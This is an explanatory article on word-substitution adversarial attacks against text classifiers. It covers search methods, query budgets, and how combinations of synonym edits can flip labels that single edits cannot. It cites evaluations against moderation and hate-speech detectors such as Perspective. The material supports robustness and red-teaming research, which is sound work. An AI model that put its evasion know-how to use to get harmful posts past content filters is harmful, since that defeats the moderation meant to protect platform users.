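# Word changes that cause misclassification only in combination: delayed-effect edits in adversarial text attacks

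## How a word-substitution attack searches for a misclassified text

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or hateful or harmless for a comment. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to the text that changes the classifier's label but would not change a human reader's. Word-substitution attacks use only edits, each of which replaces one word of the original text with a permitted substitute, usually a near-synonym. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), one edit, replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless", changed a sentiment classifier's rating of "Perfect performance by the actor" from positive with 99% confidence to negative with 100%.

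One edit was enough in that text, but the classifier misclassifies some other texts only when the attacker makes two or more edits together. Whether an attack finds such a combination depends on how it searches, and most published attacks evaluate one edit at a time.

### Scores, probabilities and the margin

A neural classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every class, and its label is the class with the highest logit. What an attack has to push down is the gap between the logit of the original class and that of its strongest rival, which Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, use as the core of their attack's objective. This gap is the margin:

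m(x) = z_y(x) − max z_k(x), the maximum running over all classes k other than y

Here x is the text, y the original class and z the logits. The label flips when the margin falls below 0. Attackers normally start from texts that the classifier gets right, so y is also the correct class.

Most classifiers convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so anyone who sees the probabilities can calculate the margin.

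*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) gives an example in which a classifier marked a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 94.76% certainty. An attack tried 26 rewordings before it replaced "Despite" with "Given", which switched the label to "no propaganda" with 54.65% certainty. The margin fell from about 2.9 to about −0.2. An edit that lowered it by only 2 would have made most of that change, but the label would have stayed the same, with the probability of propaganda at about 71%.

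### The parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues split every attack into four parts. A transformation generates the substitutes, constraints remove the unacceptable ones, a goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, and a search method selects which of the remaining texts to try. Many attacks with separate names differ in only one part, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, so the division has proved useful.

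Substitutes come mostly from three sources. A thesaurus such as WordNet provides synonyms, but some may fit a different sense of the word from the one the author meant. Word embeddings, which represent words as points in space, provide a word's nearest neighbours. In ordinary embeddings these include opposites, such as "slow" for "fast", so attackers prefer embeddings adjusted to move opposites apart. A masked language model, trained to fill gaps in sentences, provides words that fit the context but can change the meaning.

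Attacks therefore limit which substitutions are allowed. Typical constraints require the substitute to be the same part of speech, forbid changes to words like "the" and "when", cap the number of edits, or require the whole sentence to stay close to the original by some automatic measure of similarity. The goal can be any wrong label (untargeted) or one particular wrong label (targeted). These goals are the same when there are only two classes.

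These constraints approximate a human reader's judgment, sometimes poorly. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, give a simple example of an invalid attack, in which changing "she" to "he" fools a model that identifies gender but also changes the correct answer. Attacks differ widely in how often they make this kind of error. When Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, asked people to label original and altered texts from their attack TextFooler, the two labels agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs in a test of logical inference. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, by Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), human raters judged that 7% of the sampled texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. That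 attack could also delete words, and nearly all the rated texts came from attacks on a classifier specially trained to resist them, so the figures do not apply to synonym substitution in general. Still, an attack's success rate is of little use unless the reader knows which constraints the attack had to meet.

The search method is the component that matters for combinations of edits, and studying it requires keeping the other three fixed. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, criticize earlier work for often failing to do this. New attacks changed the search method and the constraints together, so readers couldn't tell whether an attack succeeded more often because it searched better or because its constraints were looser.

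### How many texts there are to try

Suppose a text has W replaceable words and each has T permitted substitutes. Every word can then stay as it is or take one of T other forms, which makes T + 1 options per word. Yoo and colleagues accordingly put the number of altered texts at

(T + 1)^W − 1

where the final 1 removes the original. Take a short film review with W = 20 and T = 10. There are 20 × 10 = 200 ways to make a single edit. For two edits one chooses 2 of the 20 words, in 190 ways, and then one of 10 substitutes for each, which gives 190 × 100 = 19,000 texts. Three edits give 1,140 × 1,000 = 1,140,000. All the combinations together come to about 6.7 × 10^20.

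Sentence-level constraints remove some of these, so the formula gives an upper limit. But 20 words is short compared with the film reviews in the widely used IMDB collection, which average 215 words. At ten substitutes per word, a review of that length would have 2.3 million possible pairs of edits. An attacker can check every one-word edit without much trouble and, for a short text, perhaps every pair. Beyond that, the search has to leave almost all combinations untried.

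### The standard greedy attack

The usual answer is greedy search, which makes the edit that looks best now and never reconsiders it. To save effort, most attacks first draw up a word importance ranking, an ordering of the words by how much the score changes when each one disappears. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, define the importance of a word w in a sentence S as

I(w) = o_y(S) − o_y(S∖w)

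where o_y is the logit of the correct class and S∖w is the sentence with a blank "mask" symbol in place of w. TextFooler uses the same idea with two differences. It deletes the word instead of masking it, and it works with the classifier's confidence scores. If the deletion by itself flips the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the score of the new class.

The rest of TextFooler's procedure is typical of the family:

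1. Compute the importance of every word in the original text, sort the words from most to least important, and drop the stop words ("the", "when" and the like).
2. Take the first word on the list. Collect up to 50 of its nearest synonyms, and keep those that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence similar enough.
3. Try each remaining synonym in the text and read off the classifier's response.
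4. If any of them flips the label, keep the one whose sentence is closest in meaning to the original, and stop.
5. If none does, make the substitution that lowers the score of the correct class most, and go on to the next word. If no substitute lowers the score, leave the word as it was.
6. If the list runs out before the label flips, report failure.

Jin and colleagues give an example of a successful attack on a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Three edits, which turned "contrived situations" into "engineered circumstances" and "totally" into "fully", changed a recurrent neural network's classification. Since the procedure stops as soon as the classification changes, neither the first edit alone nor the first two together can have been enough. Greedy search can thus find combinations, provided that each edit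 lowers the score when it is made. Step 5 discards any edit that would lower the score only after a later one.

The ranking seems mainly to help the search reach a misclassification with few edits, and only in some settings to find misclassifications that a random order would miss. Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of words, holding fixed the share of words changed, in their attack on BERT (a pretrained language model, here adapted to classify film reviews). The classifier's accuracy under attack was then 68.3% instead of 11.5%. Yoo and colleagues also tried a random order but let the search continue through every word if necessary. With WordNet synonyms on the same collection of reviews, the random order succeeded on 53.4% of texts and the deletion-based ranking on 54.0%. On longer restaurant and business reviews, with a source that offered more substitutes, the random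 order succeeded on 72.3% and the ranking on 91.9%.

Some attacks use gradients to rank the words. PWWS multiplies a word's importance by the largest score change that any of its substitutes produces, which lowers the rank of important words that have no useful synonym. Plain greedy search skips the ranking and compares every possible edit of every remaining word at each step. Of the 16 published attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt in a common framework, eight use greedy search with an importance ranking and three use another form of greedy search.

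Ranking the words first takes fewer trials than plain greedy search. In the example with 20 words and ten substitutes each, the ranking takes 20 trials and the replacements take at most 200. Plain greedy search takes up to 2,100, because it tries 200 edits at the first step, 190 at the second, and so on. Beam search multiplies that number because it carries several partly edited texts forward instead of one.

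### Queries and access

Each such trial is a query, one request to the attacked classifier. For attackers who cannot look inside the model, the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes score-based attacks, in which they receive the model's confidence scores or logits, from decision-based attacks, in which they receive only the predicted label. The literature on text more often calls the second condition hard-label access. *LBA* (2026) is a recent hard-label attack that must finish within a fixed budget of queries.

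The greedy procedure above needs scores to rank edits. With hard-label access, the attacker sees only the predicted label, so every edit that doesn't change the label gives the same result. Przybyła and colleagues give the attacker scores in BODEGA, their benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. The classifier typically labels a text "not credible" when its score exceeds 0.5. They don't limit the number of queries but record it, because real services differ widely in how many they allow.

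The number of queries can determine whether an attack is practical. Against BERT, TextFooler used an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words, 1,134 for reviews of about 215, and 4,403 for news articles of about 885. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) attacked Perspective, Google's service for scoring abusive comments, under a limit of 60 requests a minute. At that rate, the greedy attack's 220 queries on the 20-word example would take under four minutes. Trying every pair of edits would take more than five hours, and every triple about 13 days.

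### Why defenders run these attacks

Much of this work comes from people who want classifiers to withstand attack. Platforms use classifiers to filter what their users post, and someone whose post is blocked has a reason to reword it and can keep trying. Accuracy on unaltered texts doesn't show how well the filter will handle these attempts, so researchers attack the classifier themselves and report how many texts it still labels correctly, or how often the attack succeeds. In BODEGA, attacks on Google's language model Gemma were, surprisingly, up to 27% more successful than attacks on the much smaller BERT.

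Becker and colleagues reran an earlier study's attacks, including TextFooler and PWWS, against hate-speech detectors, using hateful texts written by language models. They again found that word-level attacks evaded the detectors most often. OpenAI's newer moderation model resisted the attacks slightly better than its predecessor. The measured success rates were sensitive to the choice of texts. One detector had classified six of the original study's 120 texts as harmless before anyone changed a word, and on a fresh random sample the success rates averaged about six percentage points lower.

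Defenders can also add the successful attacks, correctly labelled, to the training data. When Jin and colleagues did this, BERT's accuracy under attack on film reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%.

A robustness figure of this kind depends on the search that produced it. A text counts as safe if the attack failed to change its classification, but the attack may have failed only because it never tried a permitted combination of edits that works. For the given substitutes and constraints, the measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a poor search overestimates it. NIST describes a history of published defences that looked sound under weak attacks until stronger attacks broke them.

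## What it means for a word change to have a delayed effect

An edit that fails to flip the label may still lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Or it may have no effect, or even raise that confidence, until the attacker changes another word as well. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the edit's effect both alone and in combination with other edits.

### Gain and joint excess

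The gain of a set of edits S is the amount by which those edits lower the margin of the original text x:

G(S) = m(x) − m(x_S)

where x_S is the text after all the edits in S. The label flips when the gain exceeds the original margin. For two edits a and b, the joint excess is the gain they produce together minus the sum of their separate gains:

J(a, b) = G({a, b}) − G({a}) − G({b})

A positive joint excess means that the edits produce a larger gain together than the sum of their separate gains. A negative value means that the combined gain is smaller than that sum, perhaps because either edit alone would have had the same effect. At zero, the combined gain equals the sum.

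Take an invented film review that a two-class classifier labels correctly with a margin of 2.0, and three possible edits, A, B and C, each to a different word:

| Edits made | Margin | Gain | Probability of the original class | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 0 | 0.881 | original |
| A | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.802 | original |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 0.881 | original |
| C | 2.1 | −0.1 | 0.891 | original |
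| A and B | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.802 | original |
| A and C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.818 | original |
| B and C | −0.3 | 2.3 | 0.426 | flipped |
| A, B and C | −0.9 | 2.9 | 0.289 | flipped |

A is a sub-threshold edit, which lowers the margin but does not flip the label on its own. B is a neutral edit, which leaves the margin unchanged on its own, and C is an adverse edit, which raises it. An attacker who tested each edit separately would keep A and discard B and C. Yet B and C together lower the margin by 2.3, enough to flip the label. Their joint excess is 2.3 − 0 − (−0.1) = 2.4. The joint excess of A with B is 0.6 − 0.6 − 0 = 0, and that of A with C is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0, so A still lowers the margin by 0.6 when combined with either one.

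Researchers who explain classifiers' decisions use the same quantity. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, treat each word of a text as present or absent and write, for two features i and j and a set T of other features already present,

δ_ij F(T) = F(T ∪ {i, j}) − F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T ∪ {j}) + F(T)

This quantity equals the joint excess when F is the gain, the features are edits and T is empty, because making no edits gains nothing. It is zero when adding j has the same effect with or without i. The example given of words that should interact is a negation and the word it modifies, as in "not good".

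The definition includes the set T because the same two words can interact in one context and not in another. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) therefore averages the interaction over many subsets of the surrounding text. In the invented example, the interaction doesn't depend on context. With A already in place, the joint excess of B and C is 2.9 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.4, the same as without A. In real classifiers, the interaction usually varies with context. Averaging is sensible for explaining a classifier, but an attacker needs only one context in which the pair works, and an average can hide it.

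Three edits can also have an effect that no pair of them accounts for. The test for this extends the same pattern of alternating signs:

G(ABC) − G(AB) − G(AC) − G(BC) + G(A) + G(B) + G(C)

In the example this is zero, so the single gains and the one joint excess explain everything. When it is large, three edits may flip the label even though every pair looks harmless. Such cases may not be the norm. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) found that interactions in large language models are often hierarchical, meaning that when a larger group of features interacts, its smaller subsets tend to have effects too. However, it did not study synonym substitution, and an attacker could use any exceptions to this pattern.

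### Which edits a flip needs

Some of the edits in a successful attack may not have contributed to its success. A minimal flipping set is a set of edits that flips the label when none of its proper subsets does. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost introduced the equivalent idea for deleting words. They explain a document's classification by a set of words whose removal changes the class, but only if removing just some of them does not. For one web page that a classifier had labelled as adult content, the set had six words, including "welcome", "enter" and "adult".

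In the example, B and C form the only minimal flipping set. All three edits together also flip the label, by a wider margin, but A is unnecessary. A minimal set need not be the smallest, a distinction that Martens and Provost also draw. A text might have one minimal flipping set of two edits and another of five, if no proper subset of the five flips the label.

A delayed-effect edit is therefore one that does not flip the label alone but belongs to some minimal flipping set. Checking whether the flip disappears when the edit is undone would be simpler, but it would count too many edits. If one edit flips the label, a second restores it and a third flips it again, undoing the third removes the flip, even though the attacker could have stopped after the first. Under the stricter definition, B and C are delayed-effect edits and A is not, even though only A looks useful by itself.

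Published examples seldom show whether every edit was necessary. In the film review that Jin and colleagues altered with three edits, the first two did not flip the label, but the third might have done so alone or with just one of the others. Finding out would require testing the smaller combinations, of which there are six for three edits and 1,022 for ten. Undoing the edits one at a time is not a complete check, because undoing either of two edits may restore the original label while undoing both leaves it flipped. Fazla and colleagues instead aim for minimal changes during the search, by letting it skip a word and leave it as it was.

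### Edits that add up and edits that interact

Suppose that gains always add up, so that no combination has any joint excess. A minimal flipping set then cannot include a neutral edit, which contributes nothing to the flip, or an adverse edit, which makes the flip harder. If the set has more than one member, it must consist entirely of sub-threshold edits. For example, three edits that each gain 0.8 against a margin of 2.0 form a minimal flipping set, because all three together gain 2.4 but any two gain only 1.6. Each counts as a delayed-effect edit, but "delayed" describes them poorly, because each one visibly helps as soon as the attacker makes it and only the flip comes later.

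The same conclusion holds if edits sometimes interfere with one another, as long as no pair has a positive joint excess in any context. Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, give the condition as

f(X ∪ {a}) + f(X ∪ {b}) ≥ f(X ∪ {a, b}) + f(X)

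for every set X and every a and b outside it. An edit can then never gain more in company than it gains alone, so one that starts at zero or below stays there. It follows that a neutral or adverse edit in a minimal flipping set proves that some edits reinforce one another. B and C break the condition when X is empty, since 0 + (−0.1) is less than 2.3 + 0.

Lei and colleagues' function does not represent adverse edits, because it assigns to a set of words the best score the attacker can reach by changing any, all or none of them. It would give the word that C changes a value of 0 instead of −0.1, but the pair would still break the condition.

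Sub-threshold edits can also reinforce one another. In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) measured such a pair on a BERT classifier of IMDB film reviews. The model gave one review a probability of 0.00002432 of being negative. Substituting "get" raised this to 0.00002724, substituting "cinema" raised it to 0.00002664, and making both substitutions raised it to 0.00003141. Converted to margins, the separate gains are about 0.11 and 0.09 and the joint gain is about 0.26, an excess of about 0.05. This excess is tiny next to the starting margin of 10.6, and the pair comes nowhere near flipping the label. The example shows that the joint gain can exceed the sum of the separate gains in a real classifier, but it doesn't support a figure as large as the invented 2.4.

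It is unclear how often attacks need combinations of word changes. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) reports that a significant portion of the adversarial examples from existing methods change only one word. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) states that, for misinformation classifiers, a single replacement is usually not enough. The choice of texts, substitutes and constraints could easily account for the difference. Neither paper's remark establishes how many of the multi-word cases involve interaction and how many are weak edits adding up.

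Experiments that delete words leave the same question open. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that deleting a single word lowered BERT classifiers' accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on sentences from film reviews, 4.9 on pairs of sentences in a test of logical inference, and 1.1 on much longer question-answering texts. Deleting about half the words lowered it by 16.4, 25.7 and 17.9 points. Most texts are still classified correctly after losing one word, but many small effects would produce this pattern even if they simply added up.

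### Why the margin and not the probability

Attack papers usually report probabilities, and probabilities can make additive edits look as if they interact. Suppose three edits each lower a two-class margin by 2, taking it from 6 to 0:

| Edits made | Margin | Probability of the original class | Fall in probability at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 0.998 | |
| one | 4 | 0.982 | 0.016 |
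| two | 2 | 0.881 | 0.101 |
| three | 0 | 0.500 | 0.381 |

All three edits change the margin by the same amount, in any order. The third appears almost 25 times as powerful as the first only because the softmax function is nearly flat when the classifier is confident and steepest where the classes tie, not because the first edit made the third more powerful. For the same reason, calculating the joint excess of the first two edits from probabilities gives about 0.086, while the correct value, calculated from the margins, is zero.

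The measurements by Liu and colleagues show both effects. The word "get" raised the probability of the negative class by 2.9 millionths on the original review and by 4.8 millionths once "cinema" was in place. If the gains had been additive in the margin, the increase would still have grown to 3.2 millionths. The rest of the growth is real interaction. Pham and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating word importance from the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a class's probability to the probability of its absence. For two classes, this equals the margin up to a constant factor that depends on the base of the logarithm.

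The distortion appears when someone adds up the effects of edits or compares an edit's effect early in the search with its effect later. It doesn't matter to an attacker who only compares the available edits at one step, because with two classes, the edit that lowers the probability most also lowers the margin most.

With three or more classes, two edits can have a joint excess even if their effects on every logit are additive, because the margin is measured against the strongest rival class. Suppose a news classifier gives logits of 5 for sport, 3 for business and 2 for politics, and each of two edits raises only the politics logit, by 1. Either edit alone brings politics level with business and leaves the margin at 2. Both together put politics ahead of business and cut the margin to 1, so the edits are neutral and have a joint excess of 1. This kind of joint excess disappears if the attacker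 targets a particular wrong class and measures only the gap to that class. The joint excess in the A, B, C example cannot arise this way, because that example has only two classes.

### Where the delay is

The delay occurs in the search path, the sequence of partly edited texts that the attacker tries, and not inside the classifier. The classifier receives only the finished text, with no record of the edits that produced it, so the text with both B and C has a margin of −0.3 whichever change came first.

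If the attacker makes B first, the margin goes from 2.0 to 2.0 to −0.3, and the whole drop seems to come from C. If C comes first, the margin goes from 2.0 to 2.1 to −0.3, and the drop seems to come from B. The classifier provides no basis for choosing between these accounts. The Shapley value, which Dhamdhere and colleagues take as their starting point, is a convention from game theory for dividing a joint result. It averages what each member adds over all possible orders. Applied to all three edits, it gives 0.6 to A, 1.2 to B and 1.1 to C, which add up to the total gain of 2.9. This division is fair, but B doesn't gain 1.2 on any actual search path.

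The order of edits can still determine which texts an attacker can reach if the attack bases its list of substitutes on the current text instead of the original. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) describes this problem in an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues. That attack used the latest altered version both to find neighbouring words and to judge how well they fitted. It could therefore replace the same word repeatedly and drift away from the original meaning, and it was hard to say which texts it allowed. The 2019 paper instead fixes the permitted substitutes for every word in advance, which also fixes the set of texts the attacker can build. A substitute qualifies if it is a close neighbour of the original word and a language model gives it a probability not too far below that word's, given up to six of the original words on either side.

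Constraints can have the same effect. According to the *Constraints API Reference* for TextAttack, the framework that Morris and colleagues built, every constraint can be set to compare a new text with either the original text or the most recent one. Under the second setting, a constraint may accept a text as a small change from the previous one but reject the same text when it follows a different one, so one order of edits may pass while another fails.

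Even comparing the text with the original can block a good combination if the attack does so after each edit. For example, in a sentence that begins "The film is", changing "film" to "movies" breaks the grammar, and so does changing "is" to "are", but "The movies are" is fine. A strict grammar check after each edit would reject both changes, so the attack would never reach the final text. It would miss this combination because of the grammar check rather than the classifier's margin, so a fair count of delayed-effect edits should leave it out. The definitions above therefore assume a fixed list of substitutes and apply the constraints only to the finished text.

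### What counts as no effect

The margin is continuous, and hardly any real edit leaves it exactly unchanged. In practice, a neutral edit is one whose effect is too small for the attacker to notice or bother with, so the category depends partly on what the attacker can see. If a service rounded its probabilities to four decimal places, the four texts that Liu and colleagues measured would all show 0.0000 for the negative class, and the attacker would see neither the effects of the two sub-threshold edits nor their joint excess.

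An attacker with hard-label access sees only the predicted label, so every edit that doesn't flip it looks neutral. The helpful edit A, the harmless B and the harmful C each return the original label, as do A with B and A with C. Only the two combinations that contain both B and C change the label, so attackers need other ways to get information out of labels. A is still sub-threshold and C is still adverse, because those terms are defined by the classifier's margin, even if the attacker can't see it.

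### What the literature calls it

"Delayed-effect edit" is a description, not an established term, so a search for it in the research on text attacks will turn up little. Authors study the subject in several ways and use different names for what they find.

The closest match to "delayed effect" is probably "the subsequent influence of substitution", a phrase in *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making* (2023). Fang, Cheng and colleagues object there that mainstream attacks use the original text to fix the order in which they edit words, without considering this influence. Other authors refer to the combination itself. Lei and colleagues write of the "joint effect" of replacing several words. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) says that attacks miss "inter-word interactions" when they score words independently. *HotFlip* (2017),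 which changes characters instead of whole words, uses beam search to find changes that "work well together".

Other papers describe the problem in terms of the search. *BeamAttack* (2023) attributes the weakness of greedy search to "local optima", where no small change brings an improvement. Under Liu and colleagues' exact definition, a set of edits is a local optimum if adding, removing or exchanging one edit never raises the score. With gain as the score, A alone is a local optimum: adding B changes nothing, adding C lowers the gain to 0.5, and removing A or exchanging it for B or C lowers it further. The combination that flips the label is two steps away. Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm*, use "Butterfly Effect" for the lasting harm that poor early choices do to a beam search.

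These terms mean different things. Two edits can interact without causing difficulty, as "get" and "cinema" do, because each helps alone. Whether a set of edits is a local optimum depends on which steps the search permits. A search that could make two edits at once could go straight from the original text to B and C, so it would no longer get stuck at A alone.

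## What in a classifier makes edits depend on one another

Words don't interact in a linear classifier. It gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up, so replacing a word changes the score by the difference between the old and new weights, whatever the rest of the text contains. The joint excess is therefore always zero. Neural networks also take maxima, multiply, apply thresholds and divide attention among words, and any of these operations can make the effect of one edit depend on another.

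### Redundant evidence

The simplest case is a convolutional classifier with max pooling, which Lei and colleagues describe formally. Each of the network's filters computes a number for every short window of words in the text, and the number is high where the window matches the filter's pattern. Max pooling keeps only each filter's largest number, and the final layer computes a weighted sum of these maxima.

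Suppose a film review contains "superb" near the beginning and "delightful" near the end. Each word gives one filter the value 3, and the margin is the filter's maximum minus 1, so the original margin is 2. If the attacker replaces only "superb" with a synonym that gives the filter 0, "delightful" still gives it 3 and the margin stays at 2. Replacing only "delightful" has no effect either. Replacing both lowers the maximum to 0 and the margin to −1, so the label flips. The separate gains are 0 and the joint gain is 3, so the joint excess is 3.

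If a third word also scored 3 on the filter, replacing any one or two of the words would leave the margin unchanged, but replacing all three would flip the label. Words can be redundant without having equal scores. If "delightful" scored 2.5, replacing "superb" alone would lower the margin by 0.5, while replacing "delightful" alone would still do nothing.

These edits remove evidence for the original class. Max pooling has the opposite effect on edits that add evidence for a rival class, the case that Lei and colleagues' theorem on submodularity covers. Once one substitute word has raised the rival class's filter to 3, a second substitute that also scores 3 on that filter adds nothing.

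Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, found a weaker form of redundancy in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after training it to classify film reviews. Their method, Integrated Hessians, measures how much one word's importance depends on another word. In a sentence that applied several negative adjectives to the same film, the adjectives partly duplicated one another, so each one mattered less as their number grew. An attacker trying to make such a review look positive would probably gain little from the first replacement and more from later ones.

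### Words that change each other's meaning

Janizek and colleagues gave two classifiers the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction even though "bad" is a negative word. A convolutional network trained from scratch classified the sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence. Most of its interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". DistilBERT was also more accurate on held-out sentences, at 91% against 82%. The same five words interacted differently in the two models, so a text's wording alone doesn't determine which edits will depend on one another.

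*Beyond Word Importance* (2018) studied how an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, scored many negated phrases of fewer than ten words, such as "isn't a bad film". It measured the interaction in each phrase by subtracting the separate scores of the negation and the words it negated from the score of the whole phrase. These interactions were among the strongest in the network's scoring of short phrases. Measuring importance by leaving out one part at a time missed many of them.

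Strong negation does not necessarily produce delayed effects. As an extreme case, Janizek and colleagues use a small network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is present. Changing either feature alone always changes the output, so neither edit has a delayed effect, and changing both restores the original output.

Intensifiers, words such as "very", may offer an attacker more. Suppose that the rest of a review contributes 2 to the margin and that an intensifier multiplies the contribution of the adjective after it. "Really" multiplies by 1 and "extremely" by 3, while "unusual" contributes 0.5 and "odd" contributes −1:

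| Phrase in the review | Margin | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| really unusual | 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 0 |
| extremely unusual | 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 | −1 |
| really odd | 2 + 1 × (−1) = 1 | 1.5 |
| extremely odd | 2 + 3 × (−1) = −1 | 3.5 |

"Extremely" is an adverse edit on its own because it strengthens mild praise. Once "odd" replaces "unusual", "extremely" strengthens a criticism and flips the label. The joint excess is 3.5 − 1.5 − (−1) = 3. The max-pooling example produced only neutral edits, but multiplication can also produce edits that look harmful to the attack until another word changes.

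Words can also interact because they belong to a familiar text. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem, the ethical puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley. In their version, the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, and the model had to judge the statement "You should not pull the lever" true or false. It wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. They analysed the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", which is the margin of a classifier with those two labels. They found that both occurrences of "trolley", along with "pulling" and "lever", interacted to push the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. This is only one prompt, but it shows that a much newer language model used as a classifier can respond to a combination of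 words spread across a text.

### Attention and other nonlinear layers

Interactions can also come from parts of a network that have no obvious connection with meaning. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, give ReLU(x₁ + x₂) as a simple function that nobody can split into one contribution from x₁ and another from x₂. To see what this does to an attack, suppose the margin is

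m = 2 − 3 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and each of two edits raises one of the x values from 0 to 1. Either edit alone brings the expression inside the brackets from −1 to 0, so ReLU still returns 0 and the margin stays at 2. Both edits bring it to 1 and the margin to −1. Here the edits add evidence against the original class, but the evidence has no effect until it passes a threshold.

Transformers, the family that includes BERT and GPT models, also use attention. An attention head computes a vector called a value for each word, gives each word a weight, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The weights must sum to 1, so a word can gain weight only if others lose it.

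In a simplified example, a text has two words, each word's value is a single number, and the margin is the weighted average of the values. Both values are 2, and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the margin is 2. One edit replaces the first word with a synonym that has the same value but attracts less attention, which changes the weights to 0.5 and 0.5 and leaves the margin at 2. Another edit changes the second word's value to −4. Made alone, this edit lowers the margin to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4. Both edits together lower it to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1, because the first edit increases the weight of the word that the second edit changes.

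In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) describe each word with two numbers, one for its own effect and one for its weight in combination with others. They also prove that a single-layer transformer cannot represent an additive model, except in trivial cases. The proof uses texts that repeat one word. Each repetition changes an additive model's score by the same amount, but attention takes an average, and an average of identical values stays the same however many there are. The proof leaves out the word-order information that transformers receive, but in experiments reported in the paper, including it did not change the conclusion.

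This theorem applies less to word substitution than its title suggests, because it compares texts of different lengths and a substitution usually leaves the length unchanged. Among texts of the same length, an attention layer that gave every word equal weight would only divide a sum by a constant, so the effects of edits could still be additive. The theorem doesn't establish that any particular pair of substitutions interacts.

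Tokenisation, the division of text into the units that a model processes, is another possible cause. BERT splits some words into pieces, so a substitute may have more pieces than the original word and change how the model distributes attention. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) provides indirect evidence. The study used 63 models to test whether altered texts that fooled one classifier also fooled others. Differences in tokenisation affected the results more than differences in architecture, word embeddings or number of layers. Tokenisation evidently influences which edits work, but the experiment did not test whether it makes edits interact.

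### How much words interact in trained models

The most direct way to detect an interaction between two words is to replace them with blanks and calculate the joint excess. Tsang and colleagues do this twice for every pair of words, once with the rest of the text in place and once with the rest blank, and average the two interaction strengths. The number of model runs grows with the square of the text's length, and the test covers only two of the many possible contexts.

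Kang and colleagues measured interactions across many contexts. They took 160 film reviews, 20 in each of eight length groups, and a DistilBERT model trained to classify sentiment. For each review they masked thousands of different sets of words and recorded the logit of the positive class. They then fitted models that predict this logit from the list of words left visible. An additive model has one term for each word, while their own method, SPEX, can also include terms for groups of words. They tested the predictions on 10,000 new random maskings of each review. The table gives the average share of the variation that each model explained:

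| Words in the review | Additive model | Model with all pairs | SPEX | Terms in the SPEX model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 370 |
| 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 150 |
| 128–255 | 0.63 | too costly | 0.82 | 114 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | too costly | 0.71 | 82 |

Separate word effects explain more than half of the variation at every review length, so much of DistilBERT's behaviour is roughly additive. Interactions still matter at every length, and in the shortest reviews, including interactions between pairs of words closes three quarters of the gap between the additive model and a perfect prediction.

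The interactions may be larger in tasks that require a model to combine information. Kang and colleagues also tested a small Llama language model on questions that involved counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage. They measured how likely the model was to repeat its original answer. For passages of 32 to 63 words, the additive model explained 29% of the variation in this measure and SPEX explained 58%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for film reviews, where they measured the score of a label.

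### Few word groups or many

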